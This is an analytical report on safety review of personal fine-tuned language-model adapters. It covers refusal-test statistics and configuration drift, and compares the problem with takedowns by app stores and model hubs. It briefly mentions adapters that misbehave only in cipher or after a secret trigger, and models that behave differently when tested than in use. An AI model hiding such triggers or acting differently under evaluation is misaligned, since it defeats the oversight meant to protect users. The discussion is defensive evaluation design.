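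Suppose a reviewer sends a variant n harmful requests and it refuses all of them. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of that happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

By the statistical rule of three, a variant that refuses 300 requests out of 300 could still fail up to about 1% of the time. Testing one million variants to that standard takes 300 million answers, and each tenfold reduction in the limit takes ten times as many.

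| Prompts per variant, all refused | Upper limit on failure rate | Answers for one million variants |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 30 million |
| 300 | 1% | 300 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3 billion |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 30 billion |

If the provider retrained every adapter monthly, testing each one with 300 prompts would take about as many replies as serving its user for a month. Using the full set of 1,523 prompts would take about five times as many.

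The limit may matter less than it seems, because few variants will have a perfect record. Base models answer some harmful requests, and the provider mainly wants to know whether a variant answers many more, which takes fewer prompts to establish. For a model that refuses about 80% of requests, 300 prompts give a margin of roughly 4.5 percentage points either way, which is precise enough to detect a 20-point drop in the refusal rate. Proving that a variant almost never fails takes many more prompts, but it may be necessary for requests about, say, biological weapons, where a failure rate of 1% might be far too high.

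The rule also assumes that the reviewer drew the prompts at random from the requests that matter. Nobody has a list of all the harmful requests that people might make, so reviewers use prompts that researchers have collected or written. A clean result then applies to requests like those. It provides very little evidence about the same requests in another language or at the end of a long conversation, and none about requests in the cipher that Shenoy and colleagues' models had learned.

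Even within the set, 300 prompts can be worth fewer than 300 independent ones. Suppose they consist of 30 themes with ten versions of each, and a model that refuses one version of a request usually refuses the others. If m is the number of versions per theme and ρ is the correlation between answers on the same theme, the effective number of prompts is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With 10 versions of each theme (m) and a correlation of 0.5 between results within a theme (ρ), the 300 prompts provide about as much information as 55 independent ones, and the upper limit is 5.5% instead of 1%. A provider would do better to use more themes with fewer versions of each.

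### Sampling the fleet

The rule of three applies to variants as well as prompts. If a provider picks 3,000 variants at random, tests them thoroughly and finds none unsafe, the upper limit on the share of unsafe variants is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. In a fleet of one million, that is about 1,000 unsafe variants. At 300 prompts each, the test takes 900,000 answers, compared with 300 million for the whole fleet. To lower the limit to 100 unsafe variants, the provider would have to test 30,000 and find none unsafe. That would take nine million answers, or 3% of the number needed to test the whole fleet.

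In the example fleet, 3,800 of the 982,820 variants that remain in service are unsafe. The automated screen missed 2,000 of them, and reviewers' mistakes account for the other 1,800. A random sample of 3,000 variants should therefore contain about 12 unsafe ones. If it contained exactly 12, the provider could infer that between about 2,000 and 6,900 unsafe variants were in use. That range is wide, but without the sample the provider would have no estimate of its misses.

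The calculation assumes that the test detects every unsafe variant in the sample. If it detects only a share s, the upper limit after a clean result rises to 3/(ns). With s at 80%, finding nothing in 3,000 variants gives an upper limit of 1,250 unsafe variants in a million instead of 1,000. For adapters that misbehave only in cipher or after a secret trigger, s may be close to zero, and then no sample is large enough. Testing the sample with the same screen that approved the variants would be nearly as useless, because it would mostly miss the same unsafe variants again. The provider needs a slower, more thorough test for the sample, which is feasible because the sample is small.

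False alarms, by contrast, inflate the estimate. A test that wrongly flags 1% of acceptable variants would flag about 30 in the sample, on top of the 12 that really are unsafe, and the provider would think it had three or four times as many misses as it does. People therefore have to check the flags. At half an hour each, 42 variants take 21 hours, a small fraction of the time needed to review flags from the whole fleet.

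Weighting the sample as platforms do would help a little. Suppose the screen scored 50,000 of the released variants just below its threshold, and these included 2,800 of the 3,800 misses. If the provider tested 1,500 variants from this group and 1,500 from the rest, the margin of error for its estimate of total misses would be about a quarter smaller than with a simple random sample of the same size. The gain is modest because most of the uncertainty comes from the other 932,820 variants, where misses are rare and each one found adds more than 600 to the estimate.

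### Sampling what users receive

Meta samples views because it assumes that harm is proportional to how often people see a violation. The equivalent for a provider would be to sample the replies its users get. An unsafe adapter does no harm if its owner only asks about gardening, and a sample of replies would reflect that.

But the harmful replies would be very hard to find. Suppose each user sends ten messages a day, one message in 1,000 is a harmful request, and unsafe variants answer 20% of those requests. If users with unsafe variants make harmful requests no more often than other users, the variants the provider missed would produce about eight harmful answers a day among nearly ten million replies, or one in 1.3 million. Reviewers would have to read about four million private replies to find three. That assumption understates how common harmful answers would be, since someone who has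 deliberately removed an adapter's refusals probably intends to use it. But even if such users made harmful answers a hundred times more common, reviewers would have to read about 13,000 replies for each one they found.

A provider could use software to pick out suspicious replies and sample more heavily from them, but that would mean running a classifier over everybody's conversations. Test prompts are much less intrusive, and they produce failures far more often because every prompt is a harmful request. They measure how often a variant would fail if somebody made such a request. For most purposes, that figure is more useful before anything has gone wrong, but the provider shouldn't present it as the share of all replies that are harmful.

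### Unstable safety scores

The limits and ranges above account only for chance in the choice of prompts and variants. They depend on the assumption that a second tester would reach the same verdict on the same variant, and research on fine-tuned models gives reason to doubt this.

Fraser and colleagues found large differences in safety scores after seemingly minor changes to the fine-tuning setup, including the nine-point spread between random seeds. This variation arises in training, so the models themselves may differ. A provider that retrains an adapter on nearly the same data therefore can't assume that the old adapter's test result applies to the new one.

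Other differences come from how the test is run. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) cites evidence that changing the generation temperature substantially affects safety scores. Temperature controls how often a model picks something other than the most likely next token. At zero, the model gives nearly the same reply every time, while at higher settings it may refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on the next. A variant that answers a request 5% of the time will probably pass a single test, but a user who asks 20 times has a 64% chance of getting an answer. The provider should test at the temperature its users get and repeat the most dangerous requests.

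The researchers also found that conclusions about the effects of fine-tuning could change when they combined prompts from several benchmarks or used a different safety evaluator. This is a more serious problem than random error, because repeating the test doesn't remove it. "A loss of no more than 20 points" is a different rule with each benchmark and evaluator, and the provider's share of unsafe variants might be 2% under one combination and 6% under another. The researchers recommend measuring a model's capability together with its safety, which would at least expose broken variants such as Paul's.

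Random error causes the most misclassification when a variant's true loss is near the limit. Suppose 50,000 acceptable variants have a true loss of 15 points, the limit is 20, and the measurement has a standard error of five points. About 16% of these variants, or 7,900, would appear to exceed the limit, which is twice the number of unsafe variants the provider has missed. Averaging four independent tests of each variant would halve the standard error and reduce the number of false positives to about 1,100.

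A provider will also want to replace its prompts and judge model periodically, if only because users may learn to train adapters that pass the old test. Each replacement could change the measured prevalence, as better reviewer training did at Instagram. To separate this effect from a real change in prevalence, the provider can run both tests on the same few thousand variants when it switches. If the old test finds 12 unsafe variants and the new one finds 20, the difference comes from the test, and the provider can allow for it when comparing this month's figure with last month's.

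## After release: items that change, and takedown

A provider that samples its released variants will find some that its screen missed. It may also find some that were acceptable when approved but no longer are. App stores have faced this second problem on a large scale.

### Apps that change after approval

Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps in 2025 because their developers had altered them after approval to commit financial fraud. Such an app might enter the store as a puzzle or a calculator. Apple also reviews updates, which made up nearly 800,000 of the 2 million submissions it rejected that year. A fraudulent developer therefore has reason not to submit the change, and may instead have the app fetch new screens from a server after approval.

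The 59,000 altered apps had passed both Apple's software and a human reviewer. Apple removed 166,899 apps, about 72,000 of them in a clean-up of outdated ones, so altered apps seem to account for more than half of the rest. Apple also rejected over 22,000 submissions for hidden or undocumented features, so reviewers evidently catch some of these schemes before approval. Apple doesn't say how long the 59,000 apps stayed in the store after they changed.

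Apple's guideline 2.5.2 is meant to prevent such changes. As The Next Web quotes it, apps "may not download, install, or execute code which introduces or changes features or functionality". The rule also applies to apps with no fraudulent purpose. An app called Anything let people build small tools by describing them, so it generated and ran new code whenever a user asked. Its co-founder said Apple had blocked its updates since December 2025. He offered to show the results in a web browser instead of running them inside the app, but Apple rejected that version too and removed the app on 30 March 2026. Apple said it was enforcing its rules against apps that change their behaviour after review, not targeting this type of app.

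Apple can enforce a strict rule because most apps are useful without changing their own code. A provider of personal models can't copy that rule, because users expect a personal model to remember what they tell it and to follow new instructions, and both can change how it behaves.

### What can change while the file stays the same

A variant's behaviour can change even when its adapter's weights stay the same. The quickest way to change it is to edit the instructions that a service usually places before the user's first message, which tell the model what role to play and what to avoid. A business customer may be able to rewrite these instructions in a minute.

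Image models offer some evidence of how much wording matters. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) examined 23,947 image models whose descriptions advertised uses that at least one major hub prohibits or restricts. For 77% of them, the developer had published trigger words that bring out what the model has learned. The researchers tested 170 of the models and had another model score the pictures for harmfulness from 1 to 5. On requests of the kind each model was made for, the average score was 3.42 without the trigger words and 3.49 with them, compared with 3.07 for the base models. The trigger words therefore added little, and most of the increase came from the weights. Instructions written to weaken a language model's refusals might have a larger effect.

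Memory can also change how a chatbot behaves after release. Many chatbots save notes about a user and add them to later conversations. A note that the user is a nurse may make a model more likely to discuss lethal doses, and the note can appear overnight without anyone submitting the change for review.

A service can also load a second adapter, so that a layer uses W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ in place of W. Suppose each adapter alone lowers the refusal rate by 12 percentage points, and the provider allows a drop of at most 20. Each adapter passes, but if their effects add up, the pair lowers the rate by 24 points and should fail. The combined effect may be larger or smaller than the sum of the separate effects, so the provider has to test the pair. If each of a million users had their own adapter and could add one of 20 shared ones, say for a profession or a language, there would be 20 million possible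 pairs.

Finally, the provider may replace the base model. The adapter, BA, was trained for the weights W but is now added to different weights, W′, and nobody has tested the resulting model, W′ + BA. Smaller changes can also affect what the user receives. Software can strengthen or weaken the adapter by multiplying BA by a number before adding it. Other examples are a change of temperature, a new tool such as web search, and the loss of a filter that checked replies.

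### What the provider has to approve

An approval therefore has to cover a complete configuration:

1. the adapter file, identified by its hash;
2. the exact version of the base model;
3. any other adapters loaded with it, and the strength of each;
4. the standing instructions, and who may change them;
5. the kinds of notes that memory may hold;
6. the temperature, filters and tools.

Software can enforce most of this list. Each time it loads a variant, it can compare the hashes and settings with the approved ones and serve the base model if anything differs. Instructions and memory are harder, because freezing them would defeat the purpose of a personal model, so the provider can only approve a range. It could test each adapter under several sets of instructions and invented memories, including some that encourage the model to answer anything. Running 300 prompts under five such conditions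 would take 1,500 replies per variant, or 1.5 billion for the example fleet. Testing a few thousand variants first would show whether the conditions change the results enough to justify testing the whole fleet this way.

A new base model invalidates every approval, so the provider has to test every variant again. It can avoid an extra round of testing by changing the base model when it retrains the adapters anyway, but it can't wait a month if the new version fixes a dangerous fault. In that case, it should probably give everyone the new base model without an adapter until the tests are complete.

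The new version also changes the baseline that variants are compared against. Suppose the old base model refused 80% of harmful requests and a variant refused 65%, a loss of 15 points. If the new base model refuses 95% and the retrained variant 70%, the loss is 25 points. The variant now fails a limit of 20 points, although it has become safer. The provider has to decide whether variants should stay close to the base model or meet a fixed standard.

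Even a complete record of the configuration can't guarantee the approved behaviour, because a model can behave differently under test than in ordinary use.

### Withdrawing apps and hosted variants

When Apple removes an app, it can also close the developer's account, as it did 193,035 times in 2025. A developer who loses only the app can submit another. Delisting stops new downloads, but copies already on phones usually keep working. Apple also has some power over software on the phone because it makes the operating system. In one month in spring 2026, it stopped 2.9 million attempts to install or launch apps distributed illicitly outside its store.

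Apple can limit a removal to one country and can later reverse it. In 2025 it removed 2,045 apps in response to government demands, 1,213 of them in Russia, but kept each one available wherever the demand did not apply. To comply with a US law, it withdrew 39 apps made by ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, from its American store, and it restored them in February 2025.

A provider can withdraw a hosted variant more completely than an app store can withdraw an app. Its servers stop loading the adapter, the user's next message goes to the base model, and no one else has a copy of the adapter. If a fault in one day's training run damages 10,000 adapters, the provider can withdraw them all within minutes. If last month's adapter passed its tests and the old base model is still available, the provider could restore that version, and the user would lose very little.

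Withdrawing a variant doesn't take back the replies a user has already received. With monthly retraining, a harmful variant that screening misses may stay in use for a month before the next screening, and longer if screening misses its successor too. A hostile user can also train a new adapter on the same data, so the provider may have to stop training adapters for that account, which would be harsh if the user had caused the harm by accident.

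Withdrawing a customer's fine-tune can disrupt work that depends on it. Suppose a hospital uses one to turn doctors' notes into billing codes. If the base model produces text that the hospital's software can't read, switching to it would stop the work. Unless the danger is urgent, the provider might do better to keep the variant running behind a strict filter while the customer trains a replacement.

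### GPT-4chan

A hub has less control than a host and may also find the decision harder. Gorwa and Veale describe one such case, a model called GPT-4chan that was uploaded to Hugging Face in 2022. Yannic Kilcher, a researcher with a YouTube channel, had trained an open language model on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. He let it post on the board more than 30,000 times, then uploaded it to Hugging Face, where visitors could try it in the browser or download it. When one visitor gave it harmless tweets to continue, one reply contained only a racial slur, and another turned a sentence about climate change into an antisemitic conspiracy theory.

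Hugging Face had no content policy that covered the case. On the third day its chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote that he did not support the experiment but was prepared to leave the model up if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the features that let non-experts run it easily. The staff eventually blocked access altogether, because they could find no licence or access rule that would restrict the model to research. They disabled downloads but kept the page up so that people could still read the debate. They could do nothing about copies already downloaded.

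Delangue's first proposal is an example of what Gorwa and Veale call friction. A hub can require a login, remove a model from search results or turn off one-click use. These measures may put off a casual visitor, but they do little against someone who already has the file and can run it elsewhere or give it to others.

### Content or tool

During the dispute over GPT-4chan, one user objected that "a model is a tool". Gorwa and Veale argue that models are both tools and content, which makes them hard for hubs to moderate.

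A model counts as content to the extent that people can extract particular material from it. GPT-J, the model Kilcher started from, has memorised at least 1% of its training data. If a simple prompt makes a model reproduce an illegal document, hosting the model is much like hosting a compressed copy of the document. A complaint about such output can be precise, because the complainant can supply the prompt and the hub can try it.

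To judge a model as a tool, a moderator has to consider what people do with it. Gorwa and Veale distinguish a model's intended, realised and potential uses, and compare these to legal standards based on intent, knowledge and strict liability, which requires neither intent nor knowledge. A hub can most easily judge intended use, because the uploader has given the model a title and perhaps a description. Judging potential use requires testing the model, and judging realised use requires evidence from outside the hub.

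Intended use is easier for a hub to judge than capabilities or actual use, but the reverse is true for a provider of personal adapters. An adapter has no title or stated purpose that shows its intended use, but the provider can test what the adapter is able to do and has a record of what its user has done with it. This gives the provider better grounds for a takedown than a hub usually has, though the provider can't examine actual use without intruding on private conversations.

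### Civitai and models of real people

Civitai, the hub for image generators, opened in late 2022 with almost no moderation. In mid-2023 it prohibited showing real people in any mature or suggestive context. Software checked every uploaded image. If a model was marked as representing a real person, a moderator also had to check new images made with it before they appeared on the site. Gorwa and Veale point out that the moderator's check seemed to depend on uploaders marking their own models, which someone making sexual images of a real person was unlikely to do.

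The rules also did not stop a user from downloading one model that reproduced an actress's face and another that made pornography, and using them together at home. A moderator who checked each file separately might find nothing wrong with either. This is the problem of the second adapter again, except that Civitai could not control which files people loaded together. When Civitai began removing models, one user reported spending an hour downloading all the celebrity models they had liked, in case they disappeared.

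*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), an Oxford Internet Institute study, measured how common models of real people had become. The researchers collected the records of all 34,439 Civitai models tagged "Celebrity" up to December 2024. These had 14.9 million downloads in total, and 80% were LoRA adapters. Some needed only 20 pictures of a person and about 15 minutes of training. The subjects weren't all famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. In a separate sample, the researchers identified 2,083 models of real people by hand, and 96% depicted women.

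The tag shows that a model reproduces a real person's likeness, but not that anyone has used it to make sexual images. The researchers did not generate any images with the models, for ethical reasons. However, about 5,000 of the models were also tagged "sexy", and some descriptions mentioned training on explicit material. The models averaged about 430 downloads, so deleting a model's page could leave hundreds of copies in use.

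Hawkins and colleagues identified a loophole in Civitai's policy, which restricted the images on a model's page but did not explicitly forbid models of people who had not consented. An uploader could keep the page up by choosing sample images that complied. In Gorwa and Veale's terms, Civitai was judging the models as content, although the danger lay in their use as tools.

Civitai's rules seemed to work better where the site enforced them actively. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to produce photorealistic minors. But Wang and colleagues later searched eight hubs, without limiting the category to photorealistic images, and classified 1,105 models as advertised for sexual content involving minors.

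Civitai tightened its rules twice in 2025, partly under pressure from payment companies. In April it banned several kinds of sexual content and content depicting self-harm. It also stopped people from earning money from content depicting real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. In May it banned models of real people entirely, which was expected to hamper the making of non-consensual pornography at least temporarily, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

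### Where the removed models went

Civitai gave uploaders a short period before the May ban took effect, and users spent it making copies. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, had collected records of 231,252 Civitai models. The site had since deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, and the researchers gave a journalist a list of them. The journalist traced more than 5,000 to Hugging Face for 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is roughly one in ten, not counting copies on other sites and on people's own computers.

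The copies had names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so a search for the person's name would not find them. Volunteers had built a separate website where users could look up a deleted model by its old name, its old link or the hash of its file, and find a link to the copy. Hugging Face could presumably have used the same hashes to find the files. Exact hashes work better here than for screening new adapters, because people were uploading files that another hub had already removed. Uploaders could still get round a block, but they would have to alter the files first.

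Wang and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale at CivArchive, a site that lists models from other hubs, links to stored copies, and has no published content policy. Of the 8,318 advertised models they found there, 997 (12%) had disappeared from Civitai but were still available. The researchers didn't measure how many removed models the archive had failed to save, so their figures don't show what share of removed models survive.

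The timing suggests that the stricter rules prompted some of the copying. Of the advertised models dating from April 2025, 62% were on CivArchive, and most of those had arrived there on 24 April, the day after Civitai announced its new rules. The number of new models of this kind on Civitai itself hardly changed, with 451 in April and 446 in May.

Many of the stored copies were on Hugging Face, where Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 files to 942 collections. About 80% of the collections had an empty description or none at all. The collections belonged to only 424 accounts, so closing those accounts, as Apple does with fraudulent developers, might disrupt the archive considerably, but the owners could open new ones or move their files to another site. Two companies that run image models for customers also offered 3,930 of the advertised models, more than 1,500 of which came from CivArchive.

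Most of this evidence concerns image models, but language models spread in the same way. Meta at first gave only researchers access to its LLaMA model, but Gorwa and Veale note that people soon put it on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network with no central site that could take it down. Once a bad variant is public, review can slow its spread but can't end it.

### Who raises the alarm

A takedown starts only when somebody notices a problem, which is more likely when an item is popular. If each person who meets a fault has a chance r of reporting it, the chance that at least one of n people reports it is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. The table uses an assumed r of 0.01, or one person in a hundred.

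| People who meet the fault | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.9% |

If an app has thousands of users, at least one will almost certainly report a problem, and Apple gives them a tool for doing so. A customer's fine-tune with many users is similar, although users may complain to the customer, who then has to pass the complaint on to the provider. A personal adapter has only one user who could report it. If the owner of every one of the 3,800 missed variants in the example fleet saw a harmful reply, the provider could expect about 38 reports. Even that estimate is optimistic, because owners have little reason to complain about such replies.

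People other than the user sometimes have a reason to complain. Civitai lets users offer a reward, called a bounty, for a model they want. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) describes a notice on some bounties for models of real people that lets the person concerned or a legal representative request the bounty's removal, but someone has to find the page first. A person who loses money to a fraudulent email that a personal adapter helped write has no such page to find and cannot know which model was involved.

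Governments and regulators can also trigger a takedown, but they usually act against things they can see. In 2022 and 2023 Hugging Face removed models related to China's leader, Xi Jinping. The ones it removed in 2023 apparently imitated him singing. Hugging Face cited the underlying software's licence, which banned political use, and Gorwa and Veale could not tell who had complained. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* reports that similar models of Joe Biden's voice stayed up. A hub that acts on complaints as they arrive will treat similar models differently.

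A new EU rule depends less on individual complaints. According to *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), the rule will ban AI systems designed to make non-consensual intimate images, and systems without reasonable safeguards against them, from 2 December 2026. A regulator could enforce this against a hub's demonstration pages, where anyone can run a model in the browser, but would have far more trouble enforcing it against a personal adapter, which only its owner can use.

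A hub can monitor how people use the models it runs itself, but not the models they download. Bouchaud and Semenzin showed how much a hub might learn from such monitoring. They set up image-editing pages on Hugging Face that recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In one week they received 1,081 different requests. About 73% were sexual, and most of those asked to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the photograph. The percentages are approximate because a language model classified the requests and the researchers checked only part of its work. They also audited popular demonstration pages and found that only 3% contained code to check the results before showing them.

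A provider of personal adapters can monitor all use, because every reply comes from its servers, and it will depend on monitoring more than any app store does. A classifier could check replies as the servers send them, without anyone reading the conversations. But at ten million replies a day, a false alarm rate of only 0.1% would produce 10,000 false alarms. If the provider acted only when a user's replies set off three alarms in a week, and false alarms were independent, about 50 users a week would reach that number by chance. The provider could then run its test prompts on those users' adapters and look only at the results, keeping the conversations private.

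This rule would hardly ever catch an unsafe adapter whose owner makes one harmful request in a thousand messages. It would probably catch the more dangerous adapter whose owner makes several harmful requests a day. It would also keep flagging the nurse who asks about lethal doses, because her false alarms would not be independent. The provider would need to record that it had checked her adapter, and check again only if the configuration changed.

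## Incentives: who gains and who pays for errors

Checks like these cost money, and a company has a financial reason to pay for them only if the errors they prevent would cost it more. The same is true of the choice between the two kinds of error. Suppose an item has a probability p of being unacceptable. Blocking it costs the company B if it was in fact acceptable, and releasing it costs the company M if it was not. Blocking is cheaper on average when

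pM > (1 − p)B, or p > B / (B + M).

If wrongly blocking an acceptable item costs the company as much as missing an unacceptable one, it should block whatever is more likely than not to be unacceptable. If a missed item costs it 99 times as much as a wrongful block, it should block anything with more than a 1% chance of being unacceptable. This calculation counts only the company's own losses, so a developer's lost income or a stranger's injury affects the decision only if it leads to a fine, a lawsuit, lost customers or bad publicity for the company.

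### What Apple gains and loses

Apple earns a commission on digital purchases in the apps it approves. At the time of the Epic trial, the standard rate was 30%, with 15% for developers who made less than a million dollars a year. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Apple had chosen the 30% rate without analysing what the store cost to run. Apple earns the commission on fraudulent apps as well as legitimate ones, at least until it catches the fraud or refunds the customer.

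A wrongful block costs the developer far more than it costs Apple. iPhone owners typically use one kind of phone, and the court cited evidence that only about 2% switch to Android in a year, so a developer whom Apple rejects has few other ways to reach iPhone owners. (EU law has since forced Apple to allow other app stores there.) Apple usually loses no commission, because 83% of the apps with at least one download in 2019 were free and earned it none. In one quarter of 2017, less than half a percent of Apple accounts produced 54% of the store's billings, mostly in games. Apple would therefore notice if it wrongly blocked a hit game, but it could block many small apps without any visible effect on its revenue.

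Customers pay for most of what app review misses. 9to5Mac describes an app called KeyWatch that did nothing but show a blank screen with an unlock button, which led to a request for $8 a week. AppleInsider's *Phil Schiller expressed concern over scam apps as early as 2012* (2021) cites an estimate by the security company Avast that "fleeceware", apps that overcharge for subscriptions, cost App Store customers more than $400 million. At a 30% commission, Apple's share would be up to $120 million, less whatever it gave up in refunds.

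Apple has good reason to protect the store's general reputation but a much weaker one to catch a single scam like KeyWatch. Steve Jobs said the store's purpose was to add value to the iPhone, and Apple makes much of its money from selling phones. In its internal surveys, 50% to 62% of buyers in most countries said security and privacy were an important part of their decision to buy an iPhone. But a single scam seldom loses Apple a phone sale, especially since so few owners switch.

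### The trial evidence on motives

Epic argued that app review was a pretext for collecting the commission. It cited internal documents in which Eric Friedman, who ran Apple's fraud engineering unit, compared the store's defences to "bringing a plastic butter knife to a gunfight". He also likened app review to someone who greets tourists at a Hawaiian airport when the job called for a drug-sniffing dog. 9to5Mac, relaying a Financial Times report, notes that he may have meant only the automated checks.

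Even if he meant the whole process, weak review does not show that Apple was indifferent to fraud. In 2012 Phil Schiller, a senior executive, found that a fake version of the game *Temple Run* had become the store's most popular free app, and he asked colleagues whether anyone was "minding the store". Epic showed the email at the trial, but it does little to support the claim that review was a pretext, since Schiller was plainly furious that the app had got through.

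Apple argued in its defence that its control of distribution keeps users safe, and the court largely agreed. It found that distributing apps through one store improves security, mainly because human reviewers catch apps that pose as something else. But it also found that Apple could get the same benefit in other ways, for example by reviewing an app and then letting the developer distribute it elsewhere. Apple had always described the Mac as safe, and the judge thought a senior Apple engineer was "stretching the truth" when he claimed that Macs, which allow software from other sources, have a malware problem.

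In Epic v. Apple, an accountant testifying for Epic calculated that the App Store's operating margin was over 75% in 2018 and 2019. Apple objected that it kept no separate accounts for the store, but its own finance team had made similar calculations, and the court called the margins "extraordinarily high". The court also found that Apple had invested little in the store and had been slow to hire reviewers or adopt automated tools. It thought a rival store could have put pressure on Apple, perhaps by setting a higher standard of review. It rejected Apple's justifications for the 30% rate as pretextual, though it accepted that Apple deserved some payment. It did not find Apple to be an illegal monopolist.

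Apple could evidently have afforded more reviewers. To give each submission 12 minutes at October 2026 volume, it would need 1,390 reviewers on top of the 500 it had at the time of the trial. They would cost $139 million a year, assuming $100,000 each. In 2011, Schiller was already asking whether Apple could lower its commission once the store made a billion dollars a year in profit. The best explanation is probably that Apple sincerely wanted a safe store but spent only as much on review as its own losses from errors justified.

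A store can also gain from a wrongful block if the app competes with one of the store's own. Apple's former head of app review accused the company of using review as a weapon against competitors and said it had rejected Google Voice on a pretext. The court found little objective evidence for this. He had also written that Google Voice was among the first apps of its kind and that Apple hadn't known how to respond.

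### Britain's attempt to change Apple's incentives

In October 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority designated Apple and Google as having "strategic market status" in mobile platforms, which allows it to impose rules on them. In 2026 it instead accepted voluntary commitments from both companies and warned that it would impose formal requirements if these failed.

Apple's *Commitments Concerning App Certainty and Developer Requests for Interoperability* (2026) took effect on 1 April. The review team will work independently of the teams that make Apple's own apps. Apple will explain each rejection, and developers can appeal it or challenge the guideline itself. Apple also promises not to retaliate against developers who complain, and to restrict access to app submissions so that its own teams can't use them to compete with developers.

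Apple will publish yearly figures for British developers, starting by 31 March 2027. These will include appeals against rejections and how many succeed, which its worldwide report leaves out. The planned figures cover submissions, rejections, removals, appeals and speed, but include no estimate of how many bad apps get through.

The commitments therefore give Apple more reason to avoid wrongful blocks and delays, but no more reason to avoid missing items it should block. Apple says it will try to decide 90% of submissions within 24 hours. In October 2026 it reported an average of 1.5 days, which would meet this target only if the slowest 10% took at least six days on average. With submissions rising so fast, the easiest way for Apple to meet the target would be to review them less closely.

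Opinions differ on how much will change. Google's *An update on the CMA's assessment of our mobile ecosystem* (2026) maintains that its practices were already fair, objective and transparent. Steptoe's *The United Kingdom Competition and Markets Authority Demurs From Imposing Conduct Requirements* calls the outcome "clearly a win" for Apple and Google. PPC Land's *UK watchdog lets Apple and Google write their own rulebook* questions how independent a review team can be when it still reports to people at Apple.

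### Liability and deadlines on social platforms

Social platforms face different legal incentives in the United States and the EU. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects a platform from lawsuits over what its users post and over what it removes in good faith, so neither leaving up a harmful post nor removing an acceptable one usually costs it much in court. In the EU, a platform that learns a post is illegal must act promptly to keep its protection. Ignoring a valid complaint can therefore be expensive, while removing a lawful post rarely is.

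A deadline strengthens this effect because it leaves less time to check whether the complaint is right. Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) applied in full from 2018 until the EU's Digital Services Act replaced most of it in 2024. It gave large platforms 24 hours from a complaint to remove manifestly unlawful content, and generally seven days for other unlawful content. Fines could reach €50 million. Removing lawful posts carried no fine, and critics predicted that platforms would delete almost anything users reported.

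In the first half of 2018, YouTube removed about 27% of the items reported under Germany's Network Enforcement Act, Facebook about 21% and Twitter about 11%, according to the companies' own reports. The fines applied to systematic failures rather than single mistakes, so the pressure in any one case was weaker than the maximum fine suggests. Germany fined Facebook €2 million in 2019 for under-reporting complaints. Nobody knows how many of the removed posts were lawful, so the removal rates don't show whether the platforms removed too much.

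For a 2024 report, The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, collected comments from large Facebook pages and YouTube channels, later checked which had disappeared, and had those assessed under national law. In Germany, about 99% of the deleted comments were lawful. This is weak evidence against NetzDG because the figures were also very high in France and Sweden, where the law didn't apply. Comments can also disappear because their author or the page's owner deleted them, and platforms remove plenty of lawful material, such as spam, under their own rules.

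The Digital Services Act gives platforms some reason to avoid wrongful removals, because they have to explain their decisions and users can appeal. The Take It Down Act, a newer American law, instead encourages removal. It gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image after a valid complaint that it was published without consent, and it protects them if they remove too much in good faith. This may be right for such images, because leaving one up does severe harm, while removing a lawful one usually does little.

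### Advertisers, wages and politics

Advertisers mostly punish platforms for harmful content that moderators miss, because brands don't want their ads beside a video of a beheading. How much this matters to a platform depends on how easily it can replace those advertisers. More than a thousand companies joined a boycott of Facebook over hate speech in July 2020, yet its revenue from July to September was 22% higher than a year before, because millions of small advertisers stayed. Twitter depended more on large brands. In July 2023, nine months after buying the company and cutting its moderation staff, Elon Musk said Twitter's advertising revenue had fallen by about half.

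Moderation is expensive compared with what a post earns. Newton reported that moderators at the Arizona contractor were paid $28,800 a year. If all of Facebook's moderators had earned that, each of their three million reviews a day would have cost about 40 cents in wages. Hardly any posts bring in that much advertising revenue. A platform that cares only about profit will therefore let software make most decisions and accept errors of both kinds, unless someone outside makes the errors more expensive.

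A company can change this balance quickly, as Meta did in January 2025. Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would use its automated systems mainly against serious violations and would require higher confidence before the software removed a post, which raised the threshold in the formula. He acknowledged that Meta would catch less bad material as a result, but said it would also take down fewer innocent people's posts.

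Zuckerberg presented this as a return to free expression, and Meta's own estimate that one or two in ten removals were mistakes gave him a real reason. But he announced it two weeks before Donald Trump returned to the presidency. Trump had accused Meta of censoring conservatives and had threatened Zuckerberg with prison. When a reporter asked whether Meta was responding to his threats, Trump answered, "Probably." Wrongful removals had become much riskier for Meta politically, whether or not that influenced Zuckerberg's decision.

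### Payment companies and Civitai

Model hubs face fewer legal pressures. Gorwa and Veale wrote in 2024 that neither the rules for platforms nor the rules for AI properly covered hubs, which were largely regulating themselves. Some hubs also profit directly from use. Algorithmia, an early marketplace, took a fee each time a customer ran a model it hosted, so it would have earned money from a harmful model until someone removed it, much as Apple earns money from a fraudulent app.

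The effective pressure on Civitai came from payment companies. A card processor earns a small percentage of what a model hub's customers pay and can lose far more if its name appears in a story about sexual deepfakes, so it has a strong reason to be strict. It also can't inspect individual models, so it asks the hub to ban whole categories.

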